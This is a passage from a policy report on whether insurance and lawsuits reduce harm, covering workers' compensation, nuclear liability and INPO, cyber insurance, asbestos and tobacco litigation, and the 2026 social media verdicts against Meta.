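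Comparisons between states that passed such laws at different times are more informative. In 1976 the economist James Chelius found that deaths from machinery fell when states adopted workers' compensation. In 1987 another economist, Price Fishback, found that fatal accidents in coal mining became more common under the new laws. This is probably because factory owners could put guards on machines and check that they were still there, while mine owners had less control over how safely miners worked. Miners were paid by the ton and worked in scattered underground rooms, mostly without a supervisor. Making them spend more time propping up the roof was expensive, and a mine owner might find it cheaper to pay for the accidents.

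Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi studied more recent deaths at work, from a period when benefits were higher and insurers had decades of data. They estimated in 1990 that the American rate of fatal injuries at work might be as much as a third higher without workers' compensation. Deaths are a better measure than claims, because generous benefits also encourage workers to report minor injuries. But no state had abolished the system, so the estimate depends on a statistical model of how employers respond to the cost of benefits.

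Ben-Shahar and Logue's claim that workers' compensation has reduced injuries more than either negligence lawsuits or direct regulation is too strong in general, given what happened in the coal mines. Their claim that experience rating has improved safety mainly at larger firms is more convincing. A workshop with 20 employees may go years without an accident by luck, so an insurer gives its record little weight, and its owner's position is close to the one in the second row of the table. A company with 5,000 employees has enough accidents for an insurer to judge its safety from its record.

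### Nuclear power

With reactors, by contrast, insurers had almost no past accidents to count, and a single accident might be enormous. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, but electricity companies were reluctant to build them without insurance, and no insurer would offer enough. In March 1957 a government study by Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident it considered could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage.

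Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act. Insurers pooled their money to offer $60 million of cover for each reactor, and owners of large reactors had to buy it. The government promised to pay up to another $500 million, and nobody would owe the victims anything above the combined $560 million. The operator's cover extended to its suppliers, so victims did not have to work out which company had made the faulty part. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with a levy on every reactor owner, payable after an accident at any plant.

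Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, calls this a successful precedent and defends the cap. He argues that an electricity company with $200 million in assets could never have paid $7 billion (the judgment-proof problem), so its assets already capped its liability. Compulsory insurance well above those assets leaves victims better off than bankruptcy would. He adds that premiums for unlimited cover would have been prohibitive, and that raising an already very high cap would probably make companies build fewer plants without making each plant safer.

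The usual objection is that the cap was a subsidy. In the Brookhaven accident, victims would have recovered at most 8% of their property losses and borne the other $6.44 billion themselves. The cap was worth about $644,000 a year for each reactor if the yearly chance of such an accident was 1 in 10,000, but only about $6,400 if it was 1 in a million. Nobody knew the chance, so nobody could say how large the subsidy was. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that capping what a company owes does not limit the damage an accident can do.

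The critics seem right that it was a subsidy, and Trout seems right that victims would have had less without compulsory cover. But a larger fund for victims does not in itself make a reactor safer. Insurance does that only if insurers can tell a well-run plant from a badly run one and charge the badly run one more.

Some evidence suggests that they can. The pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers who inspect and rate each plant, and the rating can add a surcharge to the premium. According to Trout, these ratings correlate with Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) also finds a relationship between premiums and measures of safety. This suggests that insurers know which plants are safer, though it does not prove that their surcharges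 made any plant safer.

Trout also cites a 1981 study that used premiums to infer how risky insurers thought reactors were. The study's estimate was about one serious accident per 400 years of running a reactor, while the government's best-known estimate, published in 1975, was one per 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents favoured the insurers. But a premium also has to cover expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty, and insurers charge more for risks they don't understand. The method would therefore make an insurer that was only being cautious look like a good forecaster.

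### Three Mile Island and INPO

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the owner lost the reactor and the clean-up cost about $1 billion. The insurance pool had been covering American reactors for 22 years before the accident, but that was not enough to prevent it.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the electricity companies decided that they had to prevent another accident at anyone's nuclear plant. The public could get its electricity from coal or gas, so a second accident might have led the government to close every reactor. Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, told his fellow executives that "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee" (quoted in Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, where reckless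 firms could expect the economy to go on needing banks. The electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants and share what they learned.

INPO had no legal authority, but it could put a great deal of pressure on its members. Trout describes a company that kept ignoring INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of showing the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs. Insurance added to the pressure, because the industry's mutual insurer, which its policyholders own, requires its members to belong to INPO. A company that left INPO would lose that cover.

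Taylor and Wolak report that American nuclear plants produced less than half of their possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. This measures reliability more than safety, though a plant that keeps breaking down is unlikely to be safe. More importantly, there had been no major accident at an American plant since Three Mile Island. Trout gives insurers much of the credit for the improvement.

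INPO probably deserves more of the credit than the insurance pool, because the pool had been inspecting plants and charging premiums before 1979 without comparable results. The federal regulator, which employed about 4,000 people when Taylor and Wolak wrote, also deserves some. Owners had also seen at Three Mile Island that they could lose a reactor in an accident that hurt nobody outside the plant.

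### Cyber insurance

In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to tell residents when someone had stolen their personal data. Customers who learned of a theft began to sue, and insurers began selling cover for the legal costs. Insurers later also covered ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them.

American officials hoped that cyber-insurers would make companies more secure. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a meeting at the Department of Homeland Security in October 2012 on how to help the cyber-insurance market grow. The idea was that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, and offer discounts to companies that used them. Insurers could also keep up with new technology more easily than regulators, because they could revise their policies every year, while a regulation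 might take many years to pass.

The cyber insurance market grew but mostly did not improve customers' security. Many companies never reported attacks, so insurers had poor data. The data they had soon went out of date because hackers, unlike the causes of boiler explosions, adapt to new safety measures. Insurers also found it hard to check a customer's defences. They sent out long questionnaires, but a company might truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts.

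Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. *The Role of Cyber Insurance in Securing the Private Sector* (2019), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, notes that insurers had not used prices to reward better security, largely because they could not measure which products and practices helped. A company that spent heavily on security might pay the same premium as a careless competitor.

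Insurance sometimes made it harder to learn from attacks. Trout, who is generally optimistic about insurers, concedes that after a breach they have sometimes provided lawyers who, to avoid creating evidence of negligence, stopped investigators from giving the company their findings. This may have saved the insurer money in court, but it left the company less able to fix what had gone wrong.

Insurers still made money. In 2017 two worldwide attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, together cost insurers about $3 billion. Yet according to Trout, American cyber insurers paid out only 32 cents in claims for each dollar of premium that year, which he takes as a sign that they had priced catastrophic attacks fairly well. But that figure leaves out much of the NotPetya bill, which fell on other kinds of insurance. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies.

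Then, in 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims rose far faster than insurers had expected, and insurers raised premiums sharply. Schwarcz and Wolff see this as proof of how little insurers understood the risk. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. The pandemic probably added to the claims, but it cannot explain why they were already rising in 2019.

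The losses changed how insurers worked. Trout reports that they now commonly require customers to use multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. Some also scan their customers' systems continuously, often with help from the big cloud computing companies, so they no longer rely on an annual questionnaire. Ben-Shahar and Logue would have predicted these methods, but insurers adopted them more than fifteen years after the market began.

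It is not yet clear that cyber insurers have made companies much safer. The ratio of claims to premiums has returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level, but higher prices and more exclusions could have caused that without preventing any attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff wrote in September 2025 that most insurers still set prices by a customer's revenue and industry. In May 2026, FDD told policymakers that cyber insurance was not improving security behaviour. It also said that insurance covers only a small fraction of losses from cyber incidents, partly because no federal law requires companies to buy it and few business partners demand a minimum amount.

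Trout's fallback argument is that even crude premiums discourage risky activity, because a company that does more of it pays more. But revenue is a poor measure of risky activity. A premium based on revenue gives a bank no reason to choose secure over insecure software.

In 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting, the government stopped waiting for insurers to collect the data, and Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents.

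### Why insurers leave

Insurers prefer independent losses, because a bad year for one customer is then likely to be a normal year for the others. A house fire in Ohio doesn't make one in Texas more likely. But a flaw in Windows or in a large cloud service could hit thousands of customers on the same day, so many cyber insurers exclude state-sponsored attacks and limit how much cover they sell.

Insurers also tend to withdraw after a loss they did not expect. Before 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Many then excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it, and Trout reports that O'Hare Airport in Chicago had to pay over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Construction projects stalled because banks would not lend without terrorism cover. The government had to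 share the risk before insurers would offer affordable cover again.

Trout thinks it matters a great deal whether insurers have considered a danger in advance. Life insurers had long included epidemics in their calculations and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns, and some had thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

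The law can also surprise insurers. According to the Boston Fed, most large insurers stopped selling medical malpractice cover in the mid to late 1970s, as claims became more expensive and less predictable. Changes in the law and new doctor-owned mutual insurers eventually restored the market. Harm that takes decades to appear is an even bigger problem for insurers, as they later found with asbestos, because they cannot use this year's premium to correct what a factory did thirty years ago.

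When insurers withdraw, the effect depends on whether the industry can operate without cover. Builders could not after 2001, so work stopped when insurers withdrew, which forced the government to act. Steamboat owners kept running their boats without cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes insurers beginning to exclude AI from business policies.

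### When insurance reduces harm

The table compares the main cases on the points that seem to have mattered most.

| Case | Could insurers measure the risk? | Could they check the main precautions? | Did firms need cover? | Apparent effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical goods | Yes, by laboratory tests | Yes, by a label | Often, to get a mortgage | Probably large, though hard to measure |
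| Factory injuries | Yes, from many claims | Yes | Yes, by law | Fewer deaths |
| Coal mining injuries | Yes, from many claims | Seldom | Yes, by law | More deaths at first |
| Nuclear power | Partly, by inspection | Yes | Yes, by law | Some, mostly in support of INPO |
| Cyber attacks, before 2020 | Poorly | Seldom | No | Little |

Coal mining is the most instructive case because deaths rose even though customers had to buy insurance and insurers had plenty of data. Compulsory insurance seems to help only if someone can check whether customers are taking care and make them do so. Inspection also achieves little if the worst firms can refuse to buy insurance, as British factory owners with dangerous boilers could.

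Frequent losses make pricing easier, but nuclear power suggests that insurers can manage without them if enough money is at stake to justify paying for engineers. People in the industry told Trout that policies covering more than about $100 million get far more attention than others. He also cites studies in which insurance seemed to reduce large pollution accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, but did little about routine pollution or even increased it. Despite their doubts, Abraham and Schwarcz accept that mutuals and specialised insurers can be good at preventing losses. A mutual has less reason to fear that a rival will profit from its safety work, because its own members benefit.

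Liability insurance also works only if companies can be held liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a group advising California on AI policy, which had suggested that insurance alone would make companies pay for the harm they do. A company that expects never to pay damages has no reason to buy liability insurance, and if the law forces it to buy a policy anyway, the premium will be low because the insurer does not expect to pay either.

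Some compulsory schemes were never meant to prevent accidents. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, for instance, gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. It can compensate victims when nobody else does, but a careful company pays the same tax per barrel as a careless one, so preventing spills depends on regulators and on the shipowner's own liability.

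## Why did lawsuits take decades to change asbestos and tobacco?

Deaths from asbestos and cigarettes usually come decades after people first breathe in the dust or smoke. The delay made it harder to establish when the harm happened and what caused it than after a boiler explosion or a plane crash, and it gave manufacturers several ways to defeat a lawsuit.

### What a sick person has to prove

Someone with a lung disease who sues a manufacturer has to show that this type of product caused the disease, that the manufacturer's own brand contributed, and that the manufacturer knew or should have known of the danger when it sold the product. They also have to sue before a deadline. According to RAND's main study of asbestos litigation, many state courts at first counted the time from when a worker first breathed the dust, so the deadline passed long before the worker felt ill. Many legislatures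 later moved the starting point to when victims learned, or should have learned, of their injury.

Causation is difficult to prove because doctors may know that a product causes cancer without knowing what caused a particular patient's cancer. If a product multiplies the risk of a disease by R, roughly (R − 1)/R of the exposed patients would not have got the disease without it. American civil courts ask whether the product "more likely than not" caused the illness, which as a rule of thumb requires R to be above 2.

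Proving what caused a person's cancer can be much harder when there are two possible causes. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a history published by the European Environment Agency, reports that asbestos alone multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 5, smoking alone by about 10, and the two together by more than 50. Suppose 50 asbestos workers who smoke have lung cancer. Without the asbestos, about 10 of them would have it, and without the cigarettes, about 5. So asbestos was necessary for about 40 of the cancers and cigarettes for about 45. No test can tell which cancers those were, so the asbestos and cigarette companies can each blame the other's product.

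Proving all this is expensive, and American injury lawyers usually get paid only if they win. Suppose a victory is worth $300,000, the lawyer keeps a third, and the chance of winning is 10%. The lawyer can then expect an average fee of $10,000 per client. If the scientific evidence costs $500,000 to assemble and each client's work history costs another $5,000, whether the cases are worth taking depends on the number of clients.

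| Per client | One client | 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the scientific evidence | $500,000 | $500 |
| The client's own history | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected fee | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected result for the lawyer | Loss of $495,000 | Gain of $4,500 |

The manufacturer has this advantage from the start, because it can use the same experts and arguments against everyone who sues.

### Early warnings about asbestos

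Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that doesn't burn, and manufacturers put it in insulation, brakes, cement and textiles. Its dust can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that is very rare in people who have never been exposed to asbestos.

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who claimed to be the last survivor of ten people from one workroom. Gee and Greenberg point out that nobody checked the story. By 1918 American and Canadian life insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. This protected the insurers but cost the manufacturers nothing, because only the workers lost coverage.

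The historian Peter Bartrip thinks hindsight makes the early warnings about asbestos look clearer than they were. In *Too little, too late?* (1998), he notes that the women inspectors' remarks on asbestos in 1899 took up less than six lines of a 536-page report, and that an official inquiry in 1917 found no further evidence. The British asbestos industry employed fewer than 4,000 people in 1921. Sick workers tended to leave it, and doctors easily mistook their disease for tuberculosis. Bartrip is probably right that the government could not have understood the danger in 1898, though it could easily have investigated the deaths of nine people from one room.

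His argument does not excuse what happened after 1930. That year Edward Merewether, a medical inspector of factories, and his colleague C. W. Price published a study of 363 asbestos workers. About a quarter had asbestosis, including two-thirds of those who had worked in the industry for at least twenty years. In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust. The rules applied to only part of the manufacturing process and did not cover the people who cut and fitted the finished product. Inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

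Manufacturers could always reply that their factories were now cleaner. To learn whether the new conditions were safe, researchers had to wait another 20 to 25 years for any cancers to appear, and by then the factories had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this problem the "latency lacuna". In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a Rochdale factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company's directors had tried to stop him from publishing.

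In the early 1960s an American manufacturer refused to show its records to Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, so he used a trade union's instead. Through them he found insulation workers, whom most earlier research had overlooked. Of the 392 he examined with at least twenty years' experience, 339 had asbestosis, and lung cancer was seven times as common as normal.

### Clarence Borel's case

Clarence Borel installed insulation in Texas from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He testified that at the end of the day he blew dust from his nostrils "by handfuls". He knew the dust was bad for him, but his workmates said it dissolved in the lungs. Under workers' compensation he generally could not sue his employers, so in October 1969 he sued eleven manufacturers of the insulation. He died before the trial, and a jury awarded his widow $79,436.

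The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, upheld the verdict. Judge Wisdom (1973), in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation*, accepted that nobody could tell which dust had made Borel ill, but reasoned that each exposure could have made him worse, so a jury could find that every manufacturer had contributed. Unless the manufacturers could show how much of the harm each had done, each was liable for all of it.

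The manufacturers also argued that they could not have foreseen the danger until about 1968, but their own expert witness agreed that asbestosis had been common knowledge in the 1930s. They relied on a 1945 study of Navy shipyards that had found only three cases among insulation workers, but 95% of the men in it had done the job for less than ten years, usually too short a time for the disease to appear. Judge Wisdom held that a manufacturer must keep up with the science as an expert would, and must test its products. None of the defendants had tested how their products affected insulation workers.

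Borel's lawyers relied mainly on published medical research, but lawyers in later cases used discovery to obtain executives' correspondence. In 1977 they obtained letters including one from 1935, in which the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, an asbestos company, told a lawyer for the manufacturer Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Juries could now punish companies for hiding a danger as well as make them compensate the victim. Every later plaintiff could use the same letters at very little cost and had a better chance of winning with them.

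### Hundreds of thousands of claims

By the early 1980s more than 20,000 people had sued. According to RAND, law firms then screened workers near their workplaces, filed hundreds of claims together, and negotiated them as a group. Companies often agreed to pay the weak claims in order to settle the strong ones. In 1995 ten law firms handled about three-quarters of the new claims against the main defendants.

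On 26 August 1982 Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy, even though it was still profitable. The Christian Science Monitor's *Manville pulling out of the asbestos quagmire* describes it as a $1.8 billion company facing a growing number of lawsuits. Bankruptcy stopped the lawsuits for six years while a court worked out how to share the company's assets between existing victims and people who would fall ill later. A victims' group told the newspaper that most of its members with claims against Manville had died, some without receiving anything.

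The reorganised company set up a trust to pay the claims. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), the trust was to receive more than $2.5 billion over 26 years, including $615 million from insurers and annual payments of $75 million. This was far too little, and by the mid-1990s the trust was paying victims ten cents for each dollar of their claims.

RAND found that by the end of 2002 about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims against at least 8,400 companies and other organisations (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005, *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*). By then, these defendants and their insurers had spent $70 billion. Of each dollar spent, victims kept about 42 cents, while 31 cents went on the defendants' legal costs and 27 cents on the victims' own lawyers and expenses. At least 73 companies had gone bankrupt by mid-2004.

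The victims' share comes to about $41,000 per claimant, but the average is misleading because the injuries varied so much. By the late 1990s about 90% of new claims did not involve cancer, and many of the people filing them could still live normally. Some had to sue early or lose the right to sue. Several courts let them register a claim and wait to see whether they became ill, which left more money for people who were dying.

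These payments came too late to influence the decisions that caused most of the deaths. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar due in 40 years is worth about 14 cents today. An executive in 1940 who thought there was a 10% chance of having to pay would have valued a dollar of future damages at about 1.4 cents. Shavell's model leaves out this delay, which weakens deterrence even when a company has plenty of money. A former Manville manager later wrote that warnings and dust control "could have saved lives" and would probably have saved the company's shareholders too.

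Carroll and colleagues add that lawsuits deter less when lawyers run out of original manufacturers to sue and pursue companies that had little to do with the harm. Executives who think lawsuits bear no relation to their conduct have no reason to change it. The criticism is fair for the later claims, but less so for the early ones, which targeted companies that had known about the danger for decades.

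American asbestos use peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1973, the year of the *Borel* decision, and had fallen by more than 90% by 1989. The decline was not due to lawsuits alone, because the government had set its first national limits on workplace asbestos dust in 1971 and 1972, and Selikoff's work had frightened customers. The mid-1970s are the best date for closure in the United States, about 45 years after Merewether and Price's report. Mesothelioma kept killing people long afterwards. A 2004 projection that RAND cites put new American cases at about 12,500 for 2005–09 and almost 7,000 for 2045–49.

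### The ban

In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered companies to phase out most remaining asbestos products. The Fifth Circuit, the court that had decided *Borel*, overturned the ban in 1991 because the agency had not shown that milder rules would fail. Britain decided to ban white asbestos (chrysotile) in 1998, and the European Union followed a year later, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*.

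Congress made such bans easier in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned the remaining American uses of chrysotile, mainly in chlorine production, gaskets and vehicle brakes, with some deadlines years away. Chemical companies challenged the rule as too strict, while a union, firefighters and health groups challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, held that none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them or their members, so the court could not decide whether the rule was lawful.

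The ban therefore stands, and Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls it the first asbestos ban under the federal chemicals law to survive an appeal. It might not have survived a ruling on its merits, because two months earlier the same court had struck down the EPA's rule on the solvent methylene chloride (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). The 2024 asbestos rule also does not cover asbestos already in buildings, which can still harm people who repair or demolish those buildings.

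### Why smokers kept losing

Cigarette companies could argue that their customers had chosen the risk, a defence that asbestos companies could seldom use. Borel did not know what he was breathing in, whereas smokers had bought the product themselves, and after 1966 every packet carried a warning.

In 1950, large studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954, the main American manufacturers published a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to support research and saying they believed their products were not harmful. Smokers began to sue that year and filed more than 800 claims over the next four decades. Juries found for the smoker in only two, and appeal courts reversed both verdicts.

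In the early cases, tobacco companies argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger, and several courts agreed. After the Surgeon General's report of 1964 confirmed that smoking caused lung cancer, the companies argued in court that everyone knew about the danger, while publicly disputing the evidence for it. Against someone who had smoked since the 1940s, they could argue both that the company could not have known of the danger when the person started and that the smoker should have known of it later.

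Tobacco companies also refused to settle. A lawyer for R. J. Reynolds wrote in 1988 that the company won by making its opponents spend all their money. A company might sensibly spend far more on fighting a case than the case was worth, because one victory for a smoker would have encouraged thousands of other claims.

Rose Cipollone's lawsuit came closer to success than any other smoker's in this period. She began smoking in 1942, sued in 1983 and died of lung cancer in 1984. In 1988 a jury held her 80% responsible for her illness, but awarded her husband $400,000 because the manufacturer Liggett's old advertisements had amounted to a promise that its cigarettes were safe. An appeal court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal law requiring warning labels on cigarettes protected manufacturers from some claims about inadequate warnings after 1969, but not from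 claims of fraud. Her family could have had another trial, but gave up after their lawyers had spent millions of dollars.

### Leaked documents and the states' medical bills

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A few weeks later Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of internal papers from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. A paralegal at a law firm working for the company had secretly copied them. In one, from 1963, the company's top lawyer wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it.

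The papers damaged the industry's main defence, that smokers had freely chosen to smoke. A person who is addicted, and whose supplier denies that the product is addictive, has not freely chosen to go on smoking for thirty years. In 1996 a Florida jury saw some of the papers and awarded $750,000 to a smoker, Grady Carter, who collected the money in 2001.

Lawsuits by state governments weakened the defence even more. In May 1994 Mississippi sued the industry to recover what the state had spent on treating poor patients with smoking-related diseases. Because the plaintiff was not a smoker, the companies could not argue that it had accepted the risk. The state also didn't have to prove what had made any particular patient ill. If smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by ten, about 900 of every 1,000 smokers with the disease would not otherwise have got it. A state that pays to treat all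 1,000 can claim nine-tenths of the cost without identifying those 900. Florida passed a law in 1994 that let it use statistics in this way and removed the defence that smokers had accepted the risk.

More than forty states eventually sued, many with private lawyers who paid the costs in return for a share of any winnings, so the companies could no longer expect to outlast their opponents. State attorneys general later took a similar approach to Meta, before it settled. The economist Kip Viscusi objected that smokers save governments money by dying before they can collect much in pensions. That may be true as accounting, but the tobacco companies did not want to argue it to a jury.

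Liggett broke with the other tobacco companies in 1996 by settling with several states, and the next year it admitted that smoking was addictive and caused cancer. Minnesota went furthest in discovery, obtaining about 35 million pages from the industry. Its trial began in January 1998, and the companies settled in May, just before the jury was due to deliberate. Mississippi, Florida and Texas had already settled.

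### The 1998 settlement

In 1997 the companies and the states agreed on a much broader deal, worth $368.5 billion, that would have given the FDA power over tobacco and protected the industry from many lawsuits. It needed an act of Congress, and the Senate let the bill die in June 1998. That November the four largest manufacturers reached a narrower agreement with the other 46 states that did not need Congress.

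The cigarette companies promised the states about $206 billion over 25 years, and further payments for as long as they sold cigarettes. They also agreed to stop using cartoon characters and most outdoor advertising, to close the industry's lobbying and research bodies, and to put the documents from the lawsuits online. In return the states gave up their claims, but individual smokers could still sue.

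The payments depended on how many cigarettes the companies went on selling, so the settlement worked much like a tax. The manufacturers almost immediately added 45 cents to the price of a pack, which was then roughly $2, so smokers paid for most of the settlement. Economists usually find that a 10% increase in price cuts cigarette sales by about 4%, so this rise alone should have reduced them by about 9%. Sales fell by about a fifth in five years, but further price rises, state taxes and indoor smoking bans also contributed.

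The settlement's effect on smoking rates is harder to see. Federal surveys found that 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, 25% in 1997 and 21% in 2009. The rate had stopped falling in the early 1990s, and after the settlement it resumed falling at about its old pace. Smoking fell faster among high school students, whose rate had risen to 36% in 1997 and dropped to 22% by 2003.

The states spent little of the money on reducing smoking. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that between 2000 and 2005 they put about 30% of it towards health care, 23% towards budget shortfalls and less than 4% towards tobacco control. Some states sold bonds backed by future payments, which gave them and their investors a reason to hope that cigarette sales would not fall.

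### Regulation at last

The FDA tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given it the power. Congress granted that power in June 2009 with the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which lets the agency set standards for tobacco products, review new ones and restrict marketing. The agency still cannot ban cigarettes or require companies to remove all the nicotine. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the law. Its rivals complained that advertising restrictions would protect the biggest brand.

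The documents had made the industry's old position hard to defend. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, drew on them when she ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. That same year, Florida's highest court threw out a $145 billion award to a large group of smokers, but it let members of the group use many of the jury's findings about the companies' conduct in their own lawsuits, so they did not have to prove everything again.

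The settlement restricted how companies sold cigarettes but did not regulate what was in them. The best date for closure is therefore 2009, when the act passed, 59 years after the 1950 studies, although cigarettes are still about as deadly as before.

The United States might have achieved much of this without lawsuits. In Britain, where no smoker had won a case against a tobacco company, the share of adults who smoked fell from about 45% in 1974 to 21% in 2009, the same level as in the United States. High taxes, advertising restrictions and health campaigns seem to have been enough. But British researchers benefited from the American litigation. Minnesota's settlement required British American Tobacco to open millions of pages of its files to the public in a warehouse in Guildford, outside London.

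## How did social media companies come to pay after decades of legal protection?

Cigarette companies beat smokers in court for forty years by arguing that smokers had chosen the risk. Social media companies seldom faced a jury, because a federal statute let judges dismiss most lawsuits at the start. But in March 2026 two juries found against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and in August Meta agreed to pay at least $12 billion to most American states.

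### Section 230

The statute responded to a problem created by two court rulings. American law holds a newspaper responsible for what it prints, but usually spares a bookshop that doesn't know what is in its books. In 1991 a federal judge treated the online service CompuServe like a bookshop, because it did not check what people posted. In 1995 a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy like a newspaper, because Prodigy did remove offensive posts. A company could therefore reduce its liability by not moderating its forums.

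Congress changed this in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of what someone else has posted. A service keeps this protection when it removes posts in good faith.

Judges read the law broadly from the start. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the dead, and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the posts, received death threats and complained repeatedly to the company. A federal appeals court held in 1997 that he could not sue America Online, even for leaving the posts up after he complained. The court reasoned that if complaints could make a service liable, it would delete whatever anyone complained about, lawful or not.

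That is a good argument, but the rule also protected companies that ignored obvious abuse. In 2019 another appeals court dismissed a case against the dating app Grindr, brought by a man whose former boyfriend had impersonated him there and sent more than a thousand strangers to find him. Under Section 230, a company had almost no chance of being held liable for harm that reached the victim through another user's post, even if it could have prevented that harm cheaply.

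### Suing over the design

The man who sued Grindr had argued that the app was a defective product and lost, but the same argument succeeded two years later in *Lemmon v. Snap*. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car hit a tree at about 113 miles per hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed his speed on the screen. Their parents said many users believed the app would reward them for going faster than 100 miles per hour. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let the parents sue. They were accusing Snap of designing a dangerous product, much as Donald MacPherson had accused Buick, and the alleged danger did not depend on anyone posting the picture.

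Snap had made the speed filter itself, so the case was fairly easy. An endless feed is harder to classify, because it would not hold anyone's attention without other people's posts. Two judges disagreed about it. In October 2022 a federal panel sent lawsuits from around the country to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, while Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles handled those in California's state courts. Together they had thousands of claims from families and school districts.

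In 2023 Gonzalez Rogers considered each alleged defect separately. She allowed claims about weak age checks and parental controls, but held that Section 230 blocked claims that the companies should have limited session length, stopped late-night use or given the feed an end point. Kuhl let the negligence claims go ahead, reasoning that such features could hook children regardless of what the posts contained. An appeals court has since allowed addiction suits against Meta, TikTok and others to continue, according to CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*.

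The plaintiffs also had the companies' own research. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal* and to Congress. According to one slide, Instagram made body-image problems worse for a third of teenage girls. The figure came from asking girls who already had such problems, so it was much better evidence that users had told Meta about harm than that Instagram had caused it.

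Discovery uncovered a 2020 Meta study that resembled an experiment. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta dropped the project and later said the study's method was flawed. The trials of 2026 made thousands more documents public, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026).

### Two verdicts and a third trial

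A 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley brought the first case to reach a jury in Los Angeles. She said that social media had hooked her in childhood and made her mental health worse. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) describes how her lawyers concentrated on infinite scroll and videos that play automatically, while the defence repeatedly objected that they were straying into the content of posts. On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment.

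Meta could easily afford its share of the $6 million verdict. But there were thousands of similar claims, and 2,000 verdicts of that size would cost $12 billion.

The day before, a jury in New Mexico had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for harming children's mental health and safety. The state had asked for $2 billion, according to Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026), and a judge still had to decide whether Meta should also pay for programmes to repair the damage. In August, EPIC, a privacy organisation, reported a further judgment of nearly $1 billion in a related New Mexico case.

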